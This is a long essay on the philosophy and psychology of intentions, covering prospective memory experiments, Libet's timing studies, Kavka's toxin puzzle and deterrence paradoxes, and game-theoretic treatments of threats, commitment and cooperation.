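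Which responses slow down also depends on what the plan is about. Cohen, Jaudas and colleagues (2012) asked participants to press a key if a particular string of letters appeared. Participants were generally slower on items of the same kind as the target. When the target was a word, for example, they were slower on other words. If an intention affected people only by tiring or distracting them, its content should make no such difference, just as the soprano's glass would have shattered whatever words she was singing.

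### When waiting costs nothing

Remembering an intention does not always slow people's work on another task. Cohen, Jaudas and Gollwitzer (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, found no significant slowing when participants had only one or two targets to remember. The type of target also matters. Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM*, distinguish focal cues, which the ongoing task already leads people to attend to, from non-focal ones. If the task is to decide whether a string of letters is a word, reading the string is enough to recognise the word "tiger" but not to notice that a tiger is an animal, so "tiger" is a focal cue and "any animal" is a non-focal one.

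When the cue is a category, participants tend to slow down whether or not the experimenter stresses the importance of responding. In one comparison, participants whose cue was a single word slowed down only when the experimenter stressed this importance.

Smith's theory is that people can notice a cue only if they devote some attention to looking for it, so remembering an intention always takes some attention away from other tasks. She and her colleagues add that people need not look for the cue constantly. McDaniel and Einstein think that a distinctive cue can also bring an intention to mind by itself. The results with one or two targets support their view, although failing to find a significant effect on other tasks does not prove that there was none. If they are right, a plan with a simple and striking cue might have no measurable effect until the cue appears. Ada's plan could be like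 this, since a man demanding money is hard to miss.

People also adjust their watchfulness to circumstances. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, give the example of someone with a message for a friend who is more likely to be on campus than at the gym. It makes sense for her to look out for him only on campus. Experiments on whether such selective monitoring helps people remember had mixed results, but Peper and Ball (2023) combined them in *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory* and concluded that it does.

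However, people can't switch their watchfulness on and off perfectly. In a 2003 experiment, Melissa Guynn had participants memorise short lists of words while pressing keys to follow an asterisk around a screen. On some trials they also had to press Enter if the name of a fruit appeared. A number on the screen told them which kind of trial it was. On trials where they could ignore fruit, they did worse at following the asterisk when these trials alternated with fruit trials than when the trials came in a block of 24. So the plan interfered with their work even when they knew it didn't apply.

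Guynn attributes her results to two processes involved in watching for a cue. People maintain a general readiness to treat things as cues, which is slow to switch off, and they check particular items, which they can start and stop easily. Valdez and Bugg obtained the same pattern with a modified version of her design, the first replication in more than twenty years, but found little support for the theory when the ongoing task was lexical decision. The two processes may therefore depend on the kind of ongoing task.

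An intention can affect behavior even while it is on hold. In another pair of experiments, participants rated images and pressed Q whenever certain words appeared. The experimenters then told some of them that this task was finished and others that it was only suspended. Next, all of them decided whether strings of letters were words, without having to press Q for the old words. The old words slowed down participants who expected to return to the first task, but not those who thought it was over. Both groups had once planned to respond to these words, so the effect depended on still having that plan.

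Psychologists disagree about why people slow down. The traditional view is that they use up attention by monitoring for cues. On a newer view, delay theory, they choose to respond more carefully. Suppose someone classifying a string gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then responds. If she raises the threshold, she takes longer, but the thought "that's one of my words" has more time to occur to her before she presses the usual key. Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel report in *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory* that when Heathcote, Loft and Remington fitted a mathematical model of this process to people's response times in 2015, the slowing was associated with a change in the threshold.

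Anderson, Strube and McDaniel (2019), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory*, did a meta-analysis of the field and interpreted the results from both points of view. Delay doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, making people wait before responding should particularly help those with poor attention control. In an experiment with 249 participants, Ball and colleagues found that delays reduced the disadvantage of non-focal cues, but that people with poor attention control did not benefit more than others. Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022), in *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*, warn that response times measure monitoring only indirectly, and they looked for a more precise measure in their own experiment.

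Both sides of this dispute accept that the plan makes a difference and are trying to explain how. A more serious limitation is that the participants expected a cue within minutes. Ada could not have spent thirty years on the lookout, and she may have gone months without thinking of gangs. If her resolution had an effect like this, it was probably occasional. For example, she might have been slower to add up the next bill after a stranger lingered at the counter.

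### When does a decision begin?

Another group of experiments seems to suggest that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a spot move around a clock face and flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. Participants then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that usually precedes voluntary movements.

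The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare a voluntary movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it. He thought that people could still veto the movement in the remaining time. Others went further and said that the conscious intention is merely a by-product.

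Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the readiness potential begins when the brain decides to move. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned this in 2012. Brain activity constantly rises and falls at random. If someone has agreed to move whenever she likes, a random rise may take the activity over the threshold for moving. Researchers find the readiness potential by averaging the activity before many movements, so they select the moments when it happened to be rising.

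Similarly, if a river floods whenever its level reaches the top of the bank, its level averaged across many floods would rise steadily in the hour before, even though nothing had determined an hour in advance that the river would flood. On this view, the decision may come when the activity reaches the threshold, which could be close to the time Libet's participants reported.

Schurger and his colleagues tested their account by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable times and asking them to press a button at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a build-up of activity that resembled a readiness potential. The participants couldn't have been preparing to respond to the click, since they didn't know when it was coming. More likely, they happened to be closer to the threshold already. Other models may fit the recordings too, but we can no longer assume that a decision starts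 when the readiness potential does.

What people are deciding also matters. In "Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter" (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues had participants choose between charities. Deliberate choices could determine which charity received $1,000, while arbitrary choices made no difference because both charities would receive $500. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before arbitrary choices but little or no sign of it before deliberate ones. This shows that we can't simply extend Libet's result from wrist movements to decisions that people have reasons to care about. It doesn't show that conscious thought produced the deliberate choices, since some other brain activity must have led up to them.

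Libet's basic finding is also less well established than its fame suggests. A meta-analysis by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese (2021) found a broadly similar order of events across later experiments. But only six studies measured the crucial interval between the brain activity and the reported intention, and the estimate of its length was very uncertain.

People's reports of when they felt the urge to move may not be reliable. Tomáš Dominik and colleagues (2017) varied whether participants first practised reporting the time of the urge or the time of the movement. Those who began with the urge gave almost the same time for it as others gave for the movement. They reported an earlier urge only after they had practised timing their movements. So people may infer when the urge occurred instead of observing it.

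Even if Libet had been right about all this, his experiment concerned the urge to move *now*. In *Effective Intentions* (2009), the philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes proximal intentions, which are about what to do immediately, from distal ones, which are about what to do later. Ada's resolution was distal. If a man had demanded money, she would already have had the resolution for years, so it would not have come too late to affect her even if she had become aware of reaching for the telephone a third of a second late.

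Mele also points to implementation intentions as evidence that conscious planning affects what people do. In one study he discusses, all the women who had written down when and where they would examine their breasts for lumps did so within a month, compared with 53% of a control group. Sceptics can reply that the brain states underlying these plans, rather than the plans themselves, caused the women to act. But this is Kim's exclusion argument, and findings about the timing of urges do not strengthen it.

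Libet's participants had distal intentions too, because they had agreed to flex a wrist from time to time. Perhaps random activity in the brain determined the exact moment of each movement. But if they had agreed to lift a foot instead, they would presumably have felt urges to lift a foot.

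## Intentions that pay off before the time to act

Ann's resolution to stop at one beer does her good only if she keeps it. Other intentions benefit a person as soon as she has them, whatever she does later. Philosophers have mostly used a thought experiment by Gregory Kavka to discuss whether anyone can form an intention purely for such a benefit.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the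 money.

Forming this intention is harder than it looks. You would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars, and people often intend to do unpleasant things, but once the money has arrived there will be no point in drinking. You can't get around this by deciding to intend tonight and change your mind tomorrow, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink and at most, as Kavka puts it, you intend to intend to.

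You could try to give yourself a reason to drink by promising a friend who would hold you to it, or by arranging that, if you don't drink, all your money goes to a political party you dislike or a hitman kills you. The billionaire's contract rules out all of these, and it also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you were one of the rare people who never release themselves from one. Nor can you convince yourself that winning depends on drinking, since you are the first person to get the offer or, in another version, earlier winners drank less often than the losers did.

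These exclusions are needed because most of the tricks would change your reasons for drinking as well as your intention. If a hitman were waiting to kill you unless you drank, intending to drink would be no more puzzling than intending to see a dentist. Without such tricks, your only reason to intend to drink is the money, which doesn't depend on drinking.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and so are only partly under our control. If they were commands that people give themselves, you would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But you can't simply decide to intend something you see no reason to do, just as someone who would love to believe that she is healthy can't simply decide to believe it against the evidence.

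### Deterrence and autonomous effects

The puzzle grew out of earlier work on nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, since a bluff would likely be found out. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

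An intention usually matters because of the action it leads to. Kavka points out that it can also have "autonomous effects", which don't depend on anyone carrying it out. In the nuclear case, the rival holds back. Other examples would be the telephone number by Ada's till, the lunches Victor refused, and the slower responses of people waiting for a word that never appeared. An intention can have these effects through forethought or detection.

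Kavka derives three paradoxes from the nuclear case:

1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, although a vengeful one can.
3. It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt herself, so that she becomes able to form it.

The third paradox also has a version for agents who are already partly corrupt. If a nation's vengefulness is all that prevents a war, it would be wrong for its leaders to reform.

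Kavka explains the paradoxes by saying that a deliberately formed intention belongs to two acts. It is the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the intended act. We usually reach the same verdict on both acts, but here the verdicts conflict. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) likewise treats forming an intention as a mental act that we can judge by its effects on the agent and on others. But not every deterrent threat is paradoxical, because, as Lewis (1984) notes in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, forming the intention might be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky.

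A deterrent intention that works is never carried out, because it prevents the situation in which the agent would have to act. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the intention being conditional, since it also arises in the toxin puzzle, where the agent will certainly have the chance to drink the toxin that afternoon.

### An argument that you can't win

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps. Slightly rearranged, it goes as follows:

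1. By the afternoon you will already have won the money or not, and drinking won't affect which.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink, and a good reason not to.
3. You know this at midnight.
4. So at midnight you expect that you won't drink.
5. You can't intend to do something if you are convinced that you won't do it.
6. So you can't intend at midnight to drink the toxin.

Levy's main version replaces the fifth step with the claim that nobody can intend what she rightly believes to be fundamentally irrational. This claim is harder to accept, because weak-willed people seem to intend things they think they have no good reason to do. The version above avoids this problem, but it needs the fourth step, which assumes you know you will act sensibly in the afternoon.

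The argument applies only to people who can foresee their own change of mind, and people don't always know what they will do. Imagine a woman who is sure that she always does what she has decided to do. She decides at midnight to drink the toxin, wakes up a million dollars richer, and pours the toxin down the sink. She did intend to drink it, just as Victor intended to refuse bribes although he would have taken one. She was able to form the intention, and so get the money, because she was wrong about what she would do.

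### Is a plan worth adopting worth carrying out?

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reject the second step. They think you would have a good reason to drink, because drinking is part of a plan that it was rational to adopt. Suppose you value the money at 1,000 and the day of illness at −1.

| Course of events | Money | Illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | 1,000 | −1 | 999 |
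| Don't intend to drink, and don't drink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intend to drink, then don't | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last row has the highest total, but according to Levy, Gauthier denies that it describes a plan. You could end up with that outcome, but you couldn't plan it, because planning not to drink would prevent you from intending to drink. Of the two plans you can adopt, the better one includes drinking. So Gauthier thinks that when the afternoon comes, you should compare carrying out your plan (999) with never having adopted it (0), rather than comparing drinking with not drinking.

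This does not make it rational to carry out every useful intention. As MacIntosh (2013) summarises it, *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because you end up ill but rich. Retaliating after a nuclear attack presumably fails it, since by then the intention has brought no benefit and acting on it would only make things worse. On this view, forming the intention to retaliate would also be irrational.

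Gauthier had earlier gone further. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes a man and a woman on a desert island. The man makes himself disposed to ignore threats because this is his only way to avoid being enslaved. In a momentary lapse, the woman threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut, and he knows that she will do it if he refuses. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die, because the disposition had been worth acquiring, but later revised his view.

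Levy argues that even the revised view fails. Gauthier says that a plan is rational because its outcome is better than the alternative plan's. By the same standard, an action should be rational only if its outcome is better than the alternative action's, and drinking has a worse outcome than not drinking. Gauthier needs some reason to apply the standard to plans but not to the actions within them, and Levy can't find one. People who stick to good plans may do better overall than people who don't, but some of the things they do in sticking to them can still be irrational.

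Another defence is that you have promised yourself that you will drink. Levy replies that such a promise would create at most a practical obligation, meant to serve your own interests. By the afternoon it has already served them, and drinking would only hurt you.

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, objects that when you act, you control only what is still open. In the afternoon you can choose only whether to be ill. You can no longer choose whether you had the intention at midnight, so you cannot now bring about or avoid the result of 0.

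However, Bratman doesn't think people should always do what looks best to them at the time, because then Ann should order a second beer. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes Bratman's position as a middle way between that view and one that holds people too rigidly to their earlier plans. Bratman proposes to ask whether the agent would, once the plan was over, regret having followed through. Ann will be glad in the morning that she stopped at one beer. The toxin drinker will be ill in bed, knowing that she could have kept the money without drinking the toxin. So it makes sense for Ann to keep her resolution, but not for the toxin drinker to carry out her intention.

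The regret test needs justification, since it isn't obvious why later feelings should count for more than present ones. According to *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017), Bratman first stressed the practical need for stable intentions and later based the test on a wider theory of what gives an agent's attitudes authority over her conduct. Hinchman prefers to explain the stability of intentions in terms of self-trust.

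Levy also lists Richard Holton among those who think that drinking would be rational. Holton's idea that people can reasonably refuse to reopen a question suggests how someone might come to drink. If she never asked herself whether to go through with it, she might simply act on her intention. But refusing to reconsider normally protects a resolution whose benefits are still to come, and here she already has the money. She would also have to be confident at midnight that she could get through the whole morning after becoming a millionaire without asking herself why she should drink the poison, which seems possible, but not for many people.

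If someone knocks over the vial at noon, you can't drink, but the money stays in your account, so drinking is not a cause of the payment. If instead someone had made you a person who reliably carries out such plans, and you had known this about yourself, you could have formed the intention and received the money. Gauthier's argument gives people a good reason to want this disposition, but it doesn't show that someone who has it gains anything by drinking. It therefore gives more support to the view that the disposition is useful than to the view that acting on it is rational.

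### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Perhaps you could form the intention without having any reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that people sometimes seem to form intentions for their autonomous benefits, and can be rational to do so. He collects several examples from other philosophers:

- Someone settles a choice now in order to stop thinking about it and get on with an important task.
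- Someone chooses the option that she thinks she is most likely to stick to, to avoid a mismatch between what she intends now and what she does later.
- Someone sincerely intends to return a favour because this is the only way to get help today.

So the trouble with the billionaire's offer can't simply be that he is paying for an intention. But in ordinary cases like these, you usually also have a reason to do what you intend. If you choose a hotel tonight so that you can sleep, you still have a reason to stay there. This suggests a weaker rule, which Rudy-Hiller attributes to Kavka, that you can't intend to do something if you believe you will have no reason to do it.

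Howard Sobel gives an example that challenges this rule. He offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. You can keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. You have no reason to hand it over, and the slight bother is a reason not to. Yet Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, thinks that a rational agent could form this intention and get the nickel. The example has the same structure as the toxin puzzle, so the intention may be easier to form here because the bother is so small. You can expect to hand over the pencil just because you have decided to, but you can't expect to make yourself ill for that reason.

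Mintoff concludes that forming the intention must have made it rational to hand over the pencil, and asks how it could. Sobel makes fun of the idea that an intention can do this "just like that". He suggests that someone might make a decision irrevocable by force of will, as if she had handcuffed herself to the stove to keep from answering the door. Mintoff replies that being unable to do otherwise is not an intention. The handcuffed woman may want to answer the door and struggle to get free, she can't reconsider, and she doesn't base further plans on being handcuffed. A scanner that pays out for an intention therefore shouldn't pay out for this inability.

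In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) describes a character, Ted, who can win the billionaire's prize. An evil genius will make Ted drink any non-fatal liquid toxin near him unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally. Ted knows this, and he also knows that he never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to be ill anyway, so he might as well intend to drink. In the afternoon he has no reason to drink, but he would also gain nothing by abandoning his intention and so has no reason to abandon it, and he drinks intentionally for no reason.

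Mele concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because we are convinced that we won't even try to drink. We usually have this conviction because we see no reason to drink, but Ted sees no reason either and lacks the conviction. So reasons to intend can produce an intention even without reasons to act, as long as the agent doesn't expect to abandon it.

The genius is much like Frankfurt's Black, who stands ready to make Jones act but never has to step in. If Ted drinks intentionally, the genius does nothing. But unlike Jones, Ted knows about the plan, and knowing about it allows him to form his intention. If the genius had given up his plan and Ted had found out, Ted could not have won. The genius's unused plan is therefore among the causes of Ted becoming a millionaire.

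Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted can win but explains it differently. He distinguishes reasons that justify an action from motives that explain it. A criminal's motives, for example, may explain a crime without justifying it. Nothing justifies Ted's drinking, but his settled intention, which he has no reason to revoke, can serve as his motive. On this view, you can't intend to do something if you believe you will have no motive that could explain your doing it intentionally, which is what most of us believe about drinking the toxin.

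Rudy-Hiller thinks that this explains Mele's principle, because Ted expects to try only if he expects to have a motive. Rudy-Hiller admits it is hard to accept that an intention can be the motive for carrying itself out, but points out that people sometimes do things out of sheer wilfulness, just because they have decided to. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for the question of what blocks the intention, because both explanations appeal to what you believe at midnight about the afternoon, and neither requires that drinking be justified.

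### Intending and drinking as separate choices

The standard models of decision theory can't represent the billionaire's offer. As Van Hees and Roy explain in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (2007), such a model is a tree of possible actions and chance events, with a payoff at the end of each path. For an ideal agent, a plan is just a list of choices in the tree. Intentions can help her choose between equally good plans, but they can't change the payoffs.

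Van Hees and Roy use Bratman's example of two bombers to show why this is too simple. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing the explosion will also destroy the school next door. In the simplest model, both choose "bomb" and reach the same outcome. But if the children had been somewhere else, Strategic Bomber would still have dropped his bombs, and Terror Bomber would not. This difference may affect their payoffs, for example if a court prosecutes only Terror Bomber for war crimes.

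Van Hees and Roy therefore let the payoff depend on the plan *p* as well as on the path *h* that events actually take. A plan has autonomous consequences if another plan *p*′ prescribes the same actions along that path but gives a different payoff:

*ρ*(*h*, *p*) ≠ *ρ*(*h*, *p*′)

The two plans differ only off-path, in what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. Ada's thirty years without a demand are also a path, and a plan to call the police and a plan to pay prescribe the same actions along it. The formula allows these plans to have different payoffs but doesn't explain how the difference comes about. Explaining that requires a causal route from plan to payoff. A court, for instance, would need evidence of what Terror Bomber had in mind.

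The toxin puzzle requires a further change, because the payment depends on forming the intention in the first place. Van Hees and Roy make this a separate move in the tree, which comes before the choice of whether to drink. In terms of the earlier table, let *I* be 1 if you form the intention and 0 if you don't, and let *D* be 1 if you drink and 0 if you don't. If the vial stays on the table either way, your payoff is

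*U* = 1,000*I* − *D*

Forming the intention adds 1,000 and drinking subtracts 1, each regardless of the other. Someone who only maximises *U* will therefore choose *I* = 1 and *D* = 0. But van Hees and Roy also require consistency, which means that anyone who plans to form an intention to do something must plan to do it. This rules out that combination, so although a rational agent is supposed to meet both requirements, she can't do so here. The best remaining choice is *I* = 1 and *D* = 1, with a payoff of 999.

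The problem extends beyond the case of the billionaire and the toxin. Van Hees and Roy prove that in any model where an agent can intend to do one thing and later choose between that and something else, some payoffs make it impossible for the agent to satisfy all their requirements together. They don't say which requirement should be given up. Gauthier in effect keeps consistency and drinks the toxin, while Levy judges each action by its own outcome.

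Treating intending as a move also suggests that you can intend at will, as you can raise your hand, and Kavka denies this. The formula shows what would follow if you could set *I* and *D* independently, but the puzzle is about whether you can.

### Can the money cause the intention?

Everyone in this debate accepts that the intention would have an effect. If a neurosurgeon gave you the intention just before midnight and changed nothing else, the scanner would detect it and the money would arrive. You would keep the money even if she removed the intention at noon the next day. So by the intervention test, the intention is a cause of the payment, even if you never carry it out.

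The dispute is about an earlier link, from your reasons to your intention. The prospect of a million dollars can cause you to try to form the intention. Kavka imagines you gritting your teeth as midnight approaches and repeating that you will drink the toxin. The money could also lead you to hire a hypnotist, who might succeed in giving you the intention, so the billionaire forbids hypnotists. In his paper on deterrence, Kavka describes slower methods. A lazy but ambitious student may enrol at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Similarly, someone who can't form a useful intention just by deciding to might gradually become a person who can.

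So a reason to intend can cause an intention indirectly. But at least clear-sighted people without Ted's peculiarities seem unable to form the intention directly in response to the money when they see that nothing will move them to carry it out.

Ada may not have had this problem, since she may have wanted to call the police to get the gangs out of the town. But suppose her only aim had been to keep them away from her shop, and she had known that calling would just get her windows broken. She would then have had a reason to resolve to call but no reason to call, and might have found she couldn't sincerely resolve to call. She could still have bluffed, or tried to become the sort of person who gets angry enough to call anyway.

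## Threats, promises and strategies that others can read

If Ada's resolution kept anyone away from her shop, it was probably because somebody detected it. How much a detected resolution can achieve depends on what each side could gain or lose, so it helps to put numbers on her case.

Suppose the gang gains 10 if Ada pays, loses 20 if she calls the police, and gains nothing if it leaves her alone. If the gang thinks she will call with probability *q*, it can expect a demand to bring in

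10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below one third, so the gang demands money only if it thinks the chance that Ada will call is lower than that.

Ada loses 10 if she pays and nothing if the gang leaves her alone. If she calls, she loses 30 because the gang will take revenge. Suppose that when she resolves to call, the gang detects this with probability *r* and stays away. Otherwise it demands money and she calls, so her average loss is 30(1 − *r*). If she makes no resolution, the gang demands money and she pays 10. So resolving is better than paying only if *r* is more than two thirds.

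A bluff may convince the gang too. If it fails, Ada can simply pay:

| Chance of convincing the gang | Resolve, and call if asked | Bluff, and pay if asked | Always pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| 67% | −10 | −3.3 | −10 |
| 90% | −3 | −1 | −10 |

An equally convincing bluff protects Ada just as well as a real resolution and harms her less when it fails. She therefore needs a resolution only if it would be more convincing. If her bluffs would work half the time, for example, a resolution would have to work more than five times in six to be the better choice.

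Ada's resolution deters the gang only through the gang's belief that she would call. If she lost the resolution overnight but the gang was still sure she would call, the gang would stay away. If she kept the resolution but someone persuaded the gang that she would pay, the gang would demand money.

Other people's resolutions can also produce this belief. Suppose the gang can't tell shopkeepers apart but knows that 40% of them would call the police. It would lose 2 per demand on average, so it leaves everyone alone, including those who would have paid. In a large town like this, Ada's own resolution would not affect whether the gang made demands of her.

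### Commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain power over others by limiting their own choices. Ada could leave a deposit of 25 with a lawyer, to go to charity if she ever pays a gang. Paying would then cost her 35 and calling would still cost 30, so she would call even without strength of will. But the gang has to know about the deposit, or Ada has only made her own position worse.

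Schelling also pointed out that a threat is costly when it fails, whereas a promise is costly when it succeeds. If Ada's threat works, she never has to carry it out. If she promises her assistant a bonus for staying until Christmas and the assistant stays, Ada has to pay. The puzzle about unused plans therefore arises more often for threats.

Promises need commitment as well. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess a crime of his own to the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he went to the police.

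The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar problem that David Hume described between two farmers. The first farmer's corn is ripe today and the second's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but once the first has been helped, he has no selfish reason to return the help tomorrow. The second foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

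### Credible threats

Game theorists can represent Ada's case as a game in which the gang moves first and Ada responds if it demands money. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, the gang demands money and Ada pays. In another, the gang stays away, and Ada would have called if it had demanded money. Here the gang would lose 20 if it demanded money, and Ada loses nothing by her strategy because she never has to call.

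Reinhard Selten thought the second equilibrium should not count as a solution. His stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game, even points the players never reach. Once a man has demanded money, Ada loses 10 if she pays and 30 if she calls, so calling is not her best response. Her threat to call therefore isn't credible, and only the equilibrium in which she pays is subgame-perfect.

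The test assumes that Ada will do whatever costs her least when the man comes in, but a resolution is meant to stop her from doing that. If she has Holton's kind of will-power, she might call even though she would then prefer to pay. She may also value getting the gang out of town. If that is worth 25 to her, calling costs her only 5 overall, and her threat is credible without a resolution.

Her reputation could matter too. If the gang came every week and a single call would end its visits, by the fourth week Ada would have lost more by paying than by calling. Such a threat can still fail Selten's test when everyone knows which visit will be the last. On the last visit Ada has no reputation to protect, so she pays. The gang knows this, so calling on the visit before would not change what happens on the last one, and she pays then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier visit, back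 to the first.

This argument requires the players to be very sure of each other's rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in repeated games, even a slight chance that one player will act irrationally can change what it is rational for the other to do. Włodek Rabinowicz and others have criticised the assumption that players will keep expecting rational choices from someone who has just made several irrational ones. If Ada calls the police on the first three visits, it would be strange for the gang to be certain she will pay on the fourth.

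### Plans and other people's beliefs

The second equilibrium includes the entry "Ada calls if the gang demands money", which may not describe a plan of Ada's. Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that the conventional reading of a strategy as a player's plan doesn't fit the way game theorists use the term.

Part of the problem is that a strategy must cover even situations that the player's own choices rule out. Suppose Ada could sell the shop before any gang arrives, at a loss of 5. Her strategy might be to sell, but game theorists would also require it to specify what she would do if she kept the shop and a man demanded money. She doesn't need a plan for that if she is going to sell.

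We need the extra entry to work out whether she should sell. If the gang would expect her to pay, keeping the shop would cost her 10, so she should sell. If the gang would expect her to call, it would leave her alone, so she should keep the shop. The entry therefore matters because of what the gang would believe about her, and we can read it as describing that belief. Rubinstein concludes that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make the plan a good one.

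This argument is more convincing when a player's own choices rule a situation out than when the situation depends on someone else. If Ada keeps the shop, she can't be sure that no man will come in, so a plan is useful to her. The entry "Ada calls" could then describe both her plan and the gang's expectation, which need not match. If she is bluffing successfully, for example, the gang expects a call that she doesn't intend to make.

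Later work in game theory often states players' beliefs separately. Bonanno describes solutions that combine strategies with players' beliefs at each point where they might have to choose, including points they don't reach. Even then, an equilibrium in which Ada "would have called" isn't evidence that she had a resolution. It may only describe what the gang would have to expect for it to stay away.

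### How readable must people be?

David Gauthier thought that a disposition to cooperate could be in a person's own interest if other people could recognise it. His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose the payoffs to you are as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
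|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other person does, you get 1 more by defecting. But if both of you reason this way, you each get 1 when you could have had 2.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, distinguishes straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves, from constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. According to Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, Gauthier developed the idea in reply to the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who asks why it would be rational to keep an agreement if you could gain by breaking it.

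Whether it pays to be a constrained maximiser depends on three quantities:

- *s* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *m* is the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate.
- *e* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet.

Suppose all other meetings end in mutual defection, which gives each person 1. A constrained maximiser gains 1 more from each successful cooperation and loses 1 each time someone exploits her, so her average payoff is

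1 + *sm* − (1 − *s*)*e*

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2 from each person he exploits, so his average payoff is

1 + 2*se*

It follows that constrained maximisers do better if

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*s*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, their chance of recognising each other must be more than three times their chance of being taken in by a straightforward maximiser. If only a tenth are, the first chance must be more than eleven times the second. So people don't have to be perfectly readable, but the first few cooperators need to be very good at recognising each other.

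In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves Gauthier's calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, but he still thinks the argument fails to show that constrained maximisation is a rational choice. He says it can be argued that the argument applies only to one person choosing how to behave in a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing, no one can rely on *s* being fixed.

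Readability can also matter for a single decision. Capraro and Halpern (2016) discuss "translucent" players, who think that others may notice if they change their minds. For example, someone who decides to defect may worry that the other player will sense his guilt. Suppose the other player plans to cooperate but, with probability *α*, will notice a switch to defection and defect too. Switching then brings 3 − 2*α* on average, which is less than the 2 from cooperating if *α* is more than one half.

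But even if others can see what you intend, they may not know what you will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention if she would benefit from ignoring it. A builder who could read Victor's mind would have seen that he sincerely intended to refuse bribes and might never have offered him one, although Victor would have taken £20,000. To exploit Victor, the builder would have needed to know how he behaves under pressure.

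### When both sides commit

Ada resolved to call the police whatever the consequences for her. The game of Chicken shows the danger of such a resolution. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves is humiliated. Suppose the payoffs to you are these:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −1 |
| You go straight | 1 | −10 |

In a well-known example of Herman Kahn's, one driver in a game of chicken throws his steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this, he knows he must swerve or crash, so he swerves. But if both drivers throw out theirs at the same time, they crash.

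Whether you should throw out your wheel therefore depends on the probability *c* that the other driver throws out his. Suppose that a driver who still has a wheel swerves on seeing that the other has thrown his out, and that both swerve if both keep their wheels. Throwing yours out then gives you 1 − 11*c* on average, and keeping it gives you −*c*. So throwing it out is better only if *c* is below one tenth, that is, if fewer than a tenth of drivers do it.

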